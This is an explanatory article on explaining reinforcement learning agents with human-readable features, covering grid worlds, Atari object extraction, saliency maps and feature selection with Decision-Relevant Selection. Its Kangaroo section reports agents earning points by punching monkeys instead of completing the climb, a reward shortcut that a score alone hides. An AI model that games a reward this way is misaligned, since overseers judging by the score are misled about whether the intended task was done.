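# Interpreting reinforcement learning agents through human-readable features of their environment

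## Reinforcement learning agents and features people can read

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes an environment, acts in it, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Most agents now use neural networks that take in raw input, such as the pixels of a screen, and output an action. People can learn almost nothing about why an agent acted by looking at the network's numbers. One response is to describe the situation using features people already understand, such as how far the agent is from the door, how many keys it has picked up, and how much reward it has earned, and then work out how these features relate to what the agent does.

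### A small grid game

One small game can illustrate most of the vocabulary. In *Door Key*, one of the Farama Foundation's simple MiniGrid grid worlds, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door with it and walk to a green goal square. At each step it takes one *action*: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick something up, or toggle an object, which is how it opens the door. The code also includes drop and done, but these actions have no use here.

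The agent receives an *observation*, which consists of the direction it faces, a line of text stating the mission, and a 7-by-7 window of tiles. Three numbers encode the kind of object on each tile, its colour and its condition. For a door, the last number is 0 if it is open, 1 if closed and 2 if locked. The largest standard grid is 16 by 16, so most of it lies outside the window. The *state* is the whole situation, including the key behind the wall and the number of steps already used. The simulator tracks the state whether or not the agent can see it. Many papers use the two words interchangeably, which is harmless when the agent sees everything. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reserves "observation" for cases where the agent receives only part of the state.

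An *episode* is one run of the game, which ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. The *reward* is 0 for failure and 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ maximum steps) for success. With a limit of 1,000 steps, an agent that reaches the goal after 100 steps gets 0.91, and one that reaches it on the last step gets 0.1.

The *return* adds up the rewards still to come. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, write it in the standard way:

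$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+k+1}$ is the reward k + 1 steps after moment t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, that reward of 0.91 gives a return of about 0.83 when the agent is ten actions from the goal and about 0.56 when it is fifty actions away.

The agent's *policy*, π, gives each possible action a probability in each state, and training searches for a policy with a high expected return. Many agents also learn a *value estimate*, a prediction of $v^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$, the average return from state s under the policy. A related quantity, $q^\pi(s,a)$, is the average return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) trained agents on video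 games from the 1970s and 1980s, using a single network for the policy and the value estimate, whose last layer has one unit per action and one for the value.

### Engineered features and the time they cover

An engineered feature is a human-written function that takes an observation or a state and returns a number or a yes/no answer. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They called such a feature a concept and defined it as any user-defined function from the network's input to a real number. One of their examples returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Others return the difference in pawns, or a score for how freely the pieces can move. They took many of these functions from the chess engine Stockfish and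 wrote 116 more. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) allow only yes/no functions of the state, such as "Paddle Location > 0?".

In Door Key, "the door is locked" can be read directly from one tile. "Distance from the agent to the door" is a relational feature because it involves two objects. Whoever defines it must choose whether to count squares across and down or the steps in a path around the walls. Both are valid measures of distance, but they can give very different values.

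The definition also does not require that the agent be able to know the feature's value. A simulator can always report the distance to the door, but an agent whose window does not reach the door cannot read it off the current view. The definition also does not imply that the network computes anything like the feature. McGrath and colleagues computed their functions outside the network, on positions from human games, then tested whether the network contained matching information at many points from the start of its training to the end. Raman and colleagues build the features into the agent. One model predicts the yes/no answers from the raw state, and the policy chooses an action from those answers alone. This design ensures that the policy acts on the features, but the answers must still be checked for whether they are right and whether they are enough to play well.

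In 2017, Greydanus and colleagues dismissed hand-written features as impractical for agents that must learn directly from pixels. That is a fair objection to making the agent itself depend on such features. It is a weaker objection to computing them afterwards, from the simulator's records or with an object detector, while the agent still takes pixels as input, although someone still has to write the features.

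Features differ, too, in how much time they cover:

| Time scale | In Door Key | What the feature can help explain |
|---|---|---|
| One moment | Distance to the door; whether the agent holds the key | The action the agent takes now |
| A stretch of play | Keys collected so far; steps since the door opened | Actions that depend on what has already happened |
| A whole episode | Total reward; number of doors opened | Differences between episodes, or between agents |

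A total that exists only at the end of an episode cannot have influenced an action in the middle of it, though it can still help sort good runs from bad ones. Features of a stretch of play are difficult for a different reason: a single observation may not contain them. For example, no single frame shows a ball's speed, so an agent that responds to speed must use earlier frames. Greydanus and colleagues gave their agents a memory for this sort of reason. AlphaZero's input includes some history, in the form of the last eight board positions and counters for repetitions and moves.

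Reward alone is a coarse record of an episode. A version of the key game in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) gives reward only for reaching the goal, not for collecting the key or unlocking the door, and Door Key's reward works the same way. An agent that collects the key, opens the door and then runs out of time scores 0, the same as one that spends the episode turning in circles, but counts of keys collected and doors opened distinguish the two.

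The time scales also depend on each other. Raman and colleagues point out that in a game of this kind, the door's location is useful only if the agent can first get the key. So whether a current feature matters for the choice of action can depend on what happens many steps later, which is a large part of why these agents are harder to explain than a program that labels photographs.

### What a saliency map leaves out

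For agents that see images, the most common way of explaining a single action has been the saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of the input to which the agent's output is most sensitive. Greydanus and colleagues make one by blurring. They take a frame, blur a small patch around one point, feed the altered frame to the network and measure how far its scores for the actions move:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

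The symbol $\pi_u$ stands for the action scores before the network turns them into probabilities, $I_{1:t}$ for the frames up to time t, and $I'_{1:t}$ for the same frames with the current one blurred around the point (i, j). Repeating this calculation at every fifth pixel gives a map, shown in blue over the game screen. Using the value estimate instead of the action scores gives a second map, shown in red.

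Blurring is a perturbation method. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe two other families. Gradient methods compute how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. Some designers instead build an attention module into the network and display its weights. Saulières counts 15 such works among 32 on saliency maps.

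All of these methods show which part of the input matters, but not which property of that part matters or why. Suppose the map for a picture of Door Key lights up over the door. The agent's action might depend on the door's position, its colour, or whether it is locked, and blurring the door removes all three. Distance is even harder to show, because it is a relation between the agent and the door and has no patch of its own. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) makes the general point that many concepts can map to the same set of pixels, and that the maps cannot express an idea such as "aiming". A viewer supplies the idea, and different viewers may supply different ones.

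Beylier and colleagues make saliency maps easier to interpret by grouping pixels into named objects, such as the ball and the paddle. They add up the saliency within each object and average it over a fixed set of 50 inputs, which gives one number per object that researchers can track through training or compare between agents. They acknowledge that these numbers cannot by themselves establish that the policy uses the highlighted objects, so they also test the agent's behaviour. A high number for the ball also does not distinguish its position from its speed, whereas separate engineered features can.

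### An action, its return, and the value estimate

Someone who asks "Why did the agent do that?" may want different things explained. Beechey and colleagues distinguish an agent's behaviour (the action it takes), its outcomes (above all the expected return from its actions) and predictions of those outcomes, whether by the agent or an observer.

Beechey and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds its way by road signs. Each sign shows the direction of the destination and the distance to it, and the car follows the direction. At the first junction, the sign points right and the car turns right, but a left turn would have led to the destination by a route of the same length. The direction on that sign therefore explains the turn but doesn't affect how far the car travels. The distance on the sign doesn't affect the car's choices, but anyone who wants to predict the length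 of the trip would look at it first. Which feature was important therefore depends on whether the question is about the car's choices, the length of its trip, or how to predict that length, and someone asking may not notice the difference. Beechey and colleagues find this confusion in a lot of earlier work that used Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing credit.

In Door Key, the reward shrinks with every step, but the observation doesn't include the step count. Suppose an agent without memory stands next to the goal at step 100 of 1,000 in one episode and at step 900 in another, with the same view both times. Its action probabilities and value estimate are the same in both episodes because its input is the same, but the rewards are about 0.91 and 0.19. The number of steps used so far accounts for most of the difference in outcome, even though it has no effect on the agent's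 behaviour.

The agent's action and its value estimate can also depend on different parts of the input, even when one network produces both. Greydanus and colleagues found that the regions most salient for the policy were generally very different from those most salient for the value estimate.

### Predicting behaviour and finding its cause

A feature can predict what an agent does without helping to cause it. Each level of Door Key contains one key, so once the agent picks it up, the agent holds a key and no key is on the floor. If the agent then always heads for the door, "holds the key" and "no key on the floor" predict its movements equally well, and no amount of ordinary play will separate the two. A researcher has to change the game, for instance by starting the agent with a key in hand and leaving a spare on the floor. If the agent still heads for the door, holding the key is the better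 explanation. If it goes to fetch the spare, its behaviour depended on there being no key on the floor.

The distinction between correlation and causation matters for interpreting most results in the field, since fitting a model to recorded play takes less work than building altered environments. McGrath and colleagues say that their method measures correlation between human concepts and the network's internal activity, "and not causation in any forms". Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, argue that an account of why an agent acts has to describe cause and effect. They recommend simple causal statements in high-level terms, such as "the agent prefers green over red apples". Testing such a statement requires engineered features (apple, green, red) and an experiment that varies the colour while holding other things constant. Déletang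 and colleagues concede that the approach is labour-intensive.

Prediction is still useful. An operator who wants warning that a robot is about to stop may not care whether the warning sign causes the stop. But the prediction can become unreliable when features that usually occur together, such as the key in hand and the empty floor, no longer do.

### Where this work sits

The wider field is called explainable reinforcement learning. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers from it, published up to 2024, and sorted them by what they explain: 176 explain a whole policy, 90 explain single actions, and only 13 explain a particular sequence of play. Of the 238 papers fully within the field, only 55 compared their explanations with those of another method, and 55 included a user study.

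Engineered features appear in several categories of this scheme rather than forming their own. Some researchers train a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the agent. The most common surrogate is a decision tree, used in 17 works. A handful of those trees branch on objects or logical statements extracted from the raw input, so that a person can read each branch. Other researchers give each feature of the state a share of the credit for an action, or split the reward into named types and compare how much of each type they expect from each action. Readable features are already available when the environment is described in plain quantities, such as the position of a cart and the angle of the pole balanced on it, but someone has to construct them when the input is images.

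The agents in these studies are mostly controllers for games, vehicles, warehouses and robots, not large language models. Most of the saliency experiments use Atari games, and the survey also covers agents that run traffic lights, heating systems and emergency controls for power grids. Nearly all of the games and many of the other tasks run in simulators that store the exact position of every object, which is a large part of why researchers can compute readable features for them.

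## Computing features from raw observations

To turn a game screen into features people can read, a program first finds the objects and records a few properties of each, such as its type and position. It then computes relations between objects, such as distance, and finally counts events and adds up rewards over time. Each stage uses the output of the one before, so if the program misses an object, every distance and count involving that object will be wrong.

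### Finding objects in a simulator

An Atari 2600 console has 128 bytes of memory, which each game uses to keep track of its objects. In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) identified which bytes hold which object properties. They used a program to track the on-screen objects while people, random agents and trained agents played each game, and looked for bytes that changed along with an object's position. They also changed bytes one at a time to see what moved. A byte often holds something other than a plain coordinate. Some games store an offset from an anchor point, or pack an object's type and orientation into one byte, so each game needs its own decoding rules. Decoding the memory gives a list of the objects in the frame, each with its type, position, size and colour.

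The program that tracks objects on the screen finds them by colour, since each kind of object in these games has a few fixed colours and often stays within a known area. It can find only what the game draws. Reading the memory is about 50 times faster and can follow an object even when it blinks or passes behind another one.

Delfosse and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which falls when a method misses objects or reports objects that are not there. Reading memory averaged 94% on seven games, compared with 77% and 31% for two neural networks that learn to find objects without labels. However, the colour-based program supplied the reference answers for the memory method, so the 94% measures how well two hand-built methods agree. Some of the disagreement is deliberate, because the memory method keeps listing ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man while they blink.

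OCAtari's object lists leave out the background because they include only small things that the agent can interact with. The Ms. Pac-Man maze is not in the game's RAM either, so a researcher can compute the straight-line distance to a ghost, but not the distance along the corridors unless someone enters the maze by hand.

The newest tool of this kind, *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), needs no decoding because it rewrites more than 45 Atari games from scratch, with positions and velocities as ordinary variables in the code. An agent that learns from these variables completes 100 million steps in under 17 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with an average of 32 minutes for an agent that learns from pixels. The rewritten games may differ from the originals in small details of timing and collisions.

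### Detectors and vision-language models

Outside a simulator, objects cannot be read from memory, so a trained detector has to find them. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, tried this on three Atari games. A network trained without labels drew a box around each object and described its appearance in numbers, a clustering step sorted those descriptions into types, and a tracker matched objects from one frame to the next.

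The results varied a lot between games. In Pong, the best agent using the detector averaged 16.8 points out of a possible 21, against 19.0 for the best agent using OCAtari's object lists. In Boxing, the best scores were 65 with the detector and 97 with OCAtari. In Skiing, the detector labelled many trees as the player, and Grandien and colleagues did not train an agent, partly because the game is hard to learn for other reasons. They concluded that errors can build up along a pipeline with separate parts.

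In all of this work, people still decide which features to compute. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents a system called iTRACE, which hands that decision to vision-language models, AI models that take in both images and text. It has three steps:

1. GPT-4o receives a short description of the environment and some sample frames, and lists the features an agent needs to choose its next move. The researchers asked 50 times and kept the most common answer. For Skiing, the list contains the positions of the next gate's two poles, the nearest tree and the skier, plus the skier's horizontal speed. The model also marks features that need more than one frame, such as speed.
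2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes code to compute the features. The code works on the output of Segment Anything, a model that divides a picture into regions. The researchers generated 50 programs, discarded those that crashed or gave the same output for every image, and chose the largest group of programs with identical outputs.
3. A small neural network learns to reproduce the code's output from 7,000 images. This step is necessary because the code is too slow for training an agent. In Skiing, the network is about 20,000 times faster.

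The researchers then trained agents whose policy is a decision tree over these features. They tested these agents on a highway driving task, a grid world in which the agent looks for a red ball, and Skiing. In all three, the trees scored close to an agent that learned directly from pixels.

That is good evidence that the features are useful, but weaker evidence that they are correct. In Skiing, 36 of the 50 programs agreed with each other, but in each of the other two environments the winning group contained only two of the 50. The researchers had already discarded 74% of the programs in the grid world and 90% in the driving task because their output never changed. They attributed most of the remaining disagreement to programs scaling relative distances differently. The small network matched the code in more than 95% of cases for most yes/no features, but this comparison doesn't test whether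 the code was right. Both language models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the failure rates are probably out of date, but a check against true positions would still be worthwhile with any model.

*CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) relies less on the vision-language model, treating the objects the model picks out as noisy hints. The agent learns to reconstruct these hints as a side task and earns extra reward based on its accuracy, but its policy does not take them as input. This protects the agent from the model's mistakes, but anyone who wants to explain its behaviour with these readable features has to show separately how they relate to the policy's actions.

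### Relation functions

Once there is a list of objects, relation functions turn it into the kind of quantity people use in explanations. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define a relation function as any function that takes a fixed number of objects and returns one or more numbers. They built agents called SCoBots that choose actions using such numbers. For two objects at $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$, the basic relations are the distance along each axis and the Euclidean, or straight-line, distance:

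$$D_x = x_2 - x_1, \qquad D_y = y_2 - y_1, \qquad D_e = \sqrt{D_x^2 + D_y^2}$$

The per-axis distances are signed, so they also give the direction. In one Skiing position, the SCoBots agent steers right because the left flag of the next gate is more than 15 pixels to its right. The Euclidean distance alone would not be enough to make that decision, since it is the same for a flag on either side.

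Speed needs two frames:

$$s = \sqrt{(x_t - x_{t-1})^2 + (y_t - y_{t-1})^2}$$

Speed is measured in pixels per step, and velocity keeps the horizontal and vertical components separate. Another function handles crossing paths by extending one object's motion in a straight line and finding the point on that line closest to a second object. If a ball at (10, 20) moves one pixel right and one pixel down per step, and a paddle is at (30, 20), the closest point is (20, 30). The calculation fails if the ball bounces before reaching that point.

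Given object positions, a neural network mostly doesn't need distances computed for it, but a decision tree often does. When Delfosse and colleagues removed such relations, agents with neural policies did significantly worse in only one of nine games. Agents with decision trees did worse in six, because a tree compares one number at a time with a threshold and has no simple way to subtract one position from another. Computing the relations also takes time, since ten objects form 45 pairs. In Kangaroo, training took about 21 hours with the full set of features and 6 hours with a reduced set.

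### A worked example

Suppose an agent stands at (1, 1) on a grid and a key lies at (4, 5). The agent picks up the key, walks to the exit and finishes after 20 steps. Each step subtracts 0.01 from the reward, picking up the key adds 0.5 and reaching the exit adds 1.

| Number | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance: 5 | √(3² + 4²) | The agent cannot move diagonally |
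| Distance in grid steps: 7 | 3 + 4 | Any wall in the way |
| Path length: 9 | Shortest route around a wall | Which way to go first |
| Total reward: 1.30 | 0.5 + 1 − 20 × 0.01 | When and how the agent earned it |

A path length of 9 is the best guide to how long the agent will take, but computing it requires a map of the walls, which object lists like OCAtari's do not include. Path length equals the number of actions only if the agent can move in any of the four directions without turning first, and in Door Key turning is a separate action.

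The total is 1.30 whether the agent picked up the key at step 9 or step 18, but the discounted return depends on the timing. With γ at 0.99, the return from the start is about 1.11 in the first case and 1.07 in the second. Different behaviour can also produce the same total. If the level had a second key worth 0.5, an agent that took 70 steps to collect both keys and reach the exit would also score 1.30 (2.00 − 0.70). Counting keys and steps would distinguish the two episodes.

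### Counting events

To count keys, a program has to recognise the moment when the agent picks one up. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) gives a standard definition of a function that does this, known as a labelling function. Its inputs are the previous state s, the action a and the new state s′, and its output is the set of events that occurred, chosen from a fixed list E:

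$$L(s, a, s') \subseteq E$$

The function uses both states to detect when something has changed. If an agent picks up a key and carries it for 30 steps, a program that checked only whether the agent was holding a key would count 30 pickups instead of one.

In a simulator these labels can be exact, but labels from sensors or a trained detector will sometimes be wrong. If a detector falsely reports a key on 1% of steps, a 500-step episode will contain about five false reports. Wrong labels also affect agents that rely on them. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) gives the example of a mining agent that mistakes another mineral for gold, heads for the depot and fails the task. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) replaces the yes/no labels with a probability for each event. The sum of these probabilities is an expected count, which is more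 accurate than a count of yes/no labels if the probabilities are well calibrated.

### How much detection error agents tolerate

Delfosse and colleagues tested whether agents could learn from imperfect object lists. They made the program miss each object 5% of the time and added random errors to the positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels on each axis. They based these levels on the performance of an existing detector. Across nine Atari games, only the Kangaroo agents did noticeably worse.

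This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The agents had neural policies and trained with the noise, so they could learn to compensate for it. The errors were also random, whereas real detectors make the same mistakes repeatedly, as when Grandien and colleagues' detector mistook trees for the skier. In Boxing, for example, the artificial noise did little harm, but a real detector lowered the best score by about a third.

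The test also measured how well the agents played, but a feature that is accurate enough for playing can still be too noisy to explain an agent's behavior. If the position errors in successive frames are independent, the change in position between two frames has an error of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 pixels, on each axis. For an object that moves 2 pixels per step, a single velocity measurement would be mostly noise. A neural policy might average out this noise over many frames, but it would mislead someone reading the value for one frame.

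### Kangaroo and the limits of reward

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who must climb from the bottom floor to the top, where monkeys hold her joey captive. The player also earns points for punching monkeys, and an agent can collect more points that way than by climbing. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Without human guidance, their SCoBots averaged 2,777 points, compared with a human score of 3,035, but did not complete the level. Someone who looked only at the score would think they played almost as well as a person. Counts of monkeys punched, floors climbed and levels completed would have revealed the problem.

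The researchers then added a reward based on the distance to the joey. With it, the agents completed the level and averaged 4,050 points. The extra reward probably explains most of the improvement, but these agents also had fewer features, and the researchers had removed every action that combined punching with a direction.

The code for the extra "distance to the joey" reward follows the route up through the building. It rewards the agent for moving left on some floors and right on others, and adds a smaller reward for moving upwards. On every other floor, the agent therefore earns reward for moving away from the joey's side of the screen. A reward based on straight-line distance would have discouraged these moves, for the same reason that a distance of 5 was a poor guide to the walled-off key.

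Other experiments support this account of what the agents had learned. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts, which should make the climb easier. Human players improved from 2,344 points to 12,200. Agents that had learned the normal game with PPO, a standard training algorithm, fell from 1,838 points to 0. Agents that trained without the enemies from the start also scored 0, so the climb seems to be hard to discover as well as poorly rewarded. The same shortcut appears in *JAXtari*'s rewritten version of the game.

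In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) tracked three skills in Kangaroo alongside the score: handling threats, moving up and collecting fruit. Standard agents mostly handled threats. A language model used the game manual and the object data to write a separate reward for each skill. Agents trained with these rewards also learned to move up and collect fruit reliably.

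### Common errors

Features computed from a simulator's memory may describe things the agent never observes. OCAtari, for example, can keep objects on its list for a few frames after the game stops drawing them. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse and colleagues guard against this by listing only objects on the screen and hiding internal variables, such as the countdown until an enemy reappears. Many Atari agents also receive greyscale images, so they can detect that a ghost has turned blue only as a change in brightness. A feature should be checked against the agent's whole input, because many agents receive the last four frames together and may still see an object that is missing from the current one.

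Features can be computed in the wrong units. Atari frames are 210 pixels high and 160 wide, and standard preprocessing shrinks them to 84 by 84. Ten pixels across become about 5.3, while ten pixels down become 4, so equal distances on the original screen can differ in the agent's input. Speed per step depends on how many frames pass between actions. A ball that moves 2 pixels per frame moves 8 pixels per step if the agent acts every four frames, and 10 if it acts every five.

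Reward also has units. Many researchers clip each reward to −1, 0 or +1 during training. In the game Frostbite, catching a fish earns 200 points and stepping on a fresh block of ice earns 10 on the first level, but after clipping each is worth 1. The game score therefore poorly describes what the agent was trained to maximise.

A feature can change suddenly when nothing in the game has. One cause is the placeholder value used for a missing object. In iTRACE's grid world, the ball's position is set to (0, −5) when the ball is out of view, so a ball last seen at (1, 4) appears to move nine squares along one axis in a single step. Grandien and colleagues fill in zeros for missing objects, although a distance of zero would normally mean that two objects are in the same place. Adding a yes/no feature for whether the object is visible, as iTRACE does for the ball, makes such values easier to interpret.

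Sorting objects by distance creates the same problem. If one tree is 30 pixels to the skier's left and another is 31 pixels to the right, a small movement can change which is nearest, and the position of "the nearest tree" jumps by about 60 pixels.

Thresholds can also cause errors in computed features. The Kangaroo reward code computes the floor number from the player's height, with a boundary every 48 pixels. Near a boundary, a detection error of 3 pixels could make the floor number switch back and forth, which would also switch the direction that earns reward. Recording the original height next to the floor number makes these errors easy to spot.

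Totals over an episode mix skill with episode length. An agent that survives twice as long has twice as much time to punch monkeys, even if it is no better at it. Dividing by the number of steps helps when measuring how often something happens, but it can make a short, lucky episode look impressive. In Skiing, longer episodes lower the total because the agent loses points at every step, and it receives a large reward at the end for the gates it passed. A slow, accurate run can therefore have the same total as a fast, careless one, so it is better to report time and gates separately. A common training setup also ends the episode whenever the agent loses a life, so the total from training may cover one life while the published score covers the whole game.

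## Choosing which features to keep

It is easy to compute far more features than anyone can follow. Raman and colleagues, for example, made 228 candidate yes/no features for Pong by applying thresholds to the positions, speeds and offsets of the ball and the two paddles. Many of these features overlap. When several features rise and fall together, as different measures of distance in a maze tend to, an explanation can be based on any one of them, so the one that matters is easy to miss.

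If the list is too short, the agent can't tell apart some situations that call for different actions. Suppose an agent in Door Key is given its own position and the door's, but not whether it holds the key. Its input is the same just before and just after it picks up the key, so it must choose its action in the same way both times, even though it should first pick up the key and then head for the door. A good short list leaves out only distinctions that don't affect what the agent should do.

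### When merging states is safe

A *state abstraction* is a rule that sorts states into groups. Every list of features defines one, because states with the same feature values fall into the same group. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) gives the example of a grid 10 squares high and 4 wide in which the agent earns reward only at the top. Moving up is always best, whatever the column, so leaving the column out reduces 40 states to 10 without lowering the reward the agent can earn.

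Few tasks are this tidy, so Abel and colleagues also merge states that are only nearly alike. They compare *action values*, the average returns q(s, a) under perfect play, and merge two states only if these values differ by at most ε for every action. In a randomly generated environment with 100 states, no two states had identical action values, so an ε of 0 merged nothing. As ε grew, the number of groups and the agent's performance both fell smoothly. In a game about a taxi that delivers passengers, performance held up until ε reached about 0.025, then dropped sharply because the agent had lost information it needed to finish the task and earned nothing for an unfinished one. Door Key also rewards the agent only for finishing, so leaving one essential feature off the list could make the agent fail just as suddenly.

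### Decision-Relevant Selection

Raman and colleagues apply the same idea to readable features. Their algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), starts from a list of candidates and keeps at most k of them. To decide which, it uses the action values q(s, a) of an agent that has already learned the task. The *Q-distance* between two states is the largest difference in value for any action:

$$D_{s,s'} = \max_a \lvert q(s,a) - q(s',a) \rvert$$

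The *abstraction error* of a set of features, written here as c, is the largest Q-distance between two states that the features fail to tell apart:

$$\epsilon(c) = \max_{s,s'\,:\,c(s)=c(s')} D_{s,s'}$$

Their example has four states in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. The agent can move left, move right or stay. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it begins in state 1 or 3, and 0 otherwise. It may use only one feature, either "the number is even" or "the number is divisible by three".

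The parity feature is enough for perfect play: stay on odd numbers and move on even ones. The other feature singles out state 3 but merges states 1, 2 and 4. The agent should stay in state 1 and leave the other two, yet it must do the same thing in all three. Its best option is to keep moving in one direction until it reaches state 3. With γ at 0.9 and a move to the right, the values are:

| Starting state | Value with "even" | Value with "divisible by three" |
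|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 8.19 |
| Average | 9.5 | 9.07 |

These averages are the 9.5 and 9.1 that Raman and colleagues report. All of the loss comes from leaving state 1. The parity feature has an abstraction error of 0 because states 1 and 3 have the same action values, as do states 2 and 4. The other feature has an abstraction error of 1.9 because staying is worth 10 in state 1 and only 8.1 in state 2.

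With more features, DRS solves an optimisation problem. Let $x_j$ be 1 if the algorithm keeps feature j, and let $Y_{s,s'}$ be 1 if it counts states s and s' as separated:

$$\min_{x,Y} \sum_{s,s'} D_{s,s'}\,(1 - Y_{s,s'}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j x_j \le k, \quad Y_{s,s'} \le \sum_j x_j\,\mathbf{1}[c_j(s) \ne c_j(s')]$$

A pair of states counts as separated only if at least one kept feature differs between them, and each pair that stays merged adds its Q-distance to the total. The full problem also requires the features to separate at least a share ρ of the pairs in which the trained agent acts differently. It lets a pair count as separated only if every pair with a larger Q-distance does too, so the algorithm deals with the worst confusions first.

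### Why exact selection is hard

Raman and colleagues prove that finding the k features that allow the best policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of candidate features grows. They start from weighted maximum coverage, a problem already known to be hard, in which the task is to choose k sets of weighted items that cover the greatest total weight. They turn each item into a pair of states that call for opposite actions, and the right action earns the item's weight. They turn each set into a feature that differs between the two states of a pair only if the set contains that item. An agent earns an item's full weight if its features distinguish the two states, and half the weight on average if they don't. The best k features therefore correspond to the best k sets, so a fast way to choose features would also solve the coverage problem quickly.

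Trying every option is also infeasible, because there are more than 10⁵⁴ ways to choose 57 features out of 228, and each would require training a new policy. DRS needs action values from only one trained agent, and it considers only the combinations of feature values that occur in play. In Pong, 1,951 combinations occurred in 200,000 steps. Selection took less than ten minutes in every environment, so the hardness result matters less in practice than it might seem.

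### What the guarantee is worth

From Abel and colleagues, Raman and colleagues take a limit on how much an agent can lose by using only the chosen features:

$$V^{*}(s) - V^{c}(s) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $V^{*}$ is the value of perfect play and $V^{c}$ is the value of the best policy that uses only the features in c. If ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the bound allows a loss of 20. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, even an agent that earns 1 at every step has a value of only 10, so the bound rules out nothing. Abel and colleagues themselves call the bound meaningless once it reaches the highest possible value. At a γ of 0.9 it is informative only when ε is below 0.05, and at 0.99 only when ε is below 0.005, although values can then be as high as 100. For the ring of four states, the bound allows a loss of 380, while the largest actual loss is 0.9.

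An older result gives a tighter limit. Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, showed that an agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) if its estimates of the action values are all within ε of the truth and it always picks the action with the highest estimate. Averaging the true action values within each group produces such estimates. With the same numbers as before, some policy that uses only the chosen features therefore loses at most 2 rather than 20. That limit is informative because it is a fifth of the maximum, but the limit for the ring is still 38, which is too high to be useful.

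Whether a learning agent finds such a policy depends on how it learns. Van Roy showed in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation* (2006) that one common way of computing values for merged states can incur losses that grow with the squared factor. Weighting each state by how often the policy visits it removes one of the two factors, but he knew of no algorithm guaranteed to find those weights. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States* (2019) describes a learning algorithm whose loss per step eventually settles at an amount proportional to ε, consistent with the smaller limit.

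The guarantee is therefore most useful when the abstraction error is zero, since using the features then loses no performance. Above zero, a smaller error is a reason to prefer one set of features over another, but it is a weak guide to how well the agent will play. Raman and colleagues also prove that DRS finds the smallest possible abstraction error, but only with the ordering constraint in place and ρ at 0. In their experiments they dropped that constraint, which had lowered performance in CartPole, and set ρ to 0.75, so the case for using this version rests on the experiments. This version minimises a total, so it can accept one very bad confusion in exchange for removing many small ones.

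### How well the selected features work

Raman and colleagues tested DRS in five environments: CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), a MiniGrid level with a key and a door, Pong, Boxing and a simulator of type 1 diabetes. In the simulator, the agent chooses an insulin dose every five minutes and loses reward when blood glucose is too high or too low. In each environment, they kept a quarter of the candidate features and trained a new agent on them. They compared DRS with choosing features at random, by how evenly each one divides the states (the variance method), and by how much each one narrows the range of action values (the greedy method).

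| Environment | DRS against the best alternative, exact features | DRS against the best alternative, after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 159% better | 40% better |
| MiniGrid | 28% better | 87% better |
| Pong | Worse | 4% better |
| Boxing | 5% better | 0.5% better |
| Diabetes simulator | 44% better | Not tested |

The percentages compare rewards on a scale from 0 to 100, so they depend on what counts as zero. For the diabetes simulator, the researchers set both ends of the scale after seeing how all the policies performed, and a different zero would change the 44%. The gains in CartPole and MiniGrid are large enough to be convincing, but the gains in Boxing are small.

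In MiniGrid, DRS kept 11 of 44 features on average, including three of the four for the direction the agent faces. If each of those four stands for one direction, three are enough to work out the last. The variance and greedy methods kept none of the four, although an agent needs to know which way it is facing to predict what "move forward" will do. DRS also kept a feature for the key's vertical position but none for its horizontal position. That may be enough for good play, but an explanation that mentioned only the key's vertical position would be odd.

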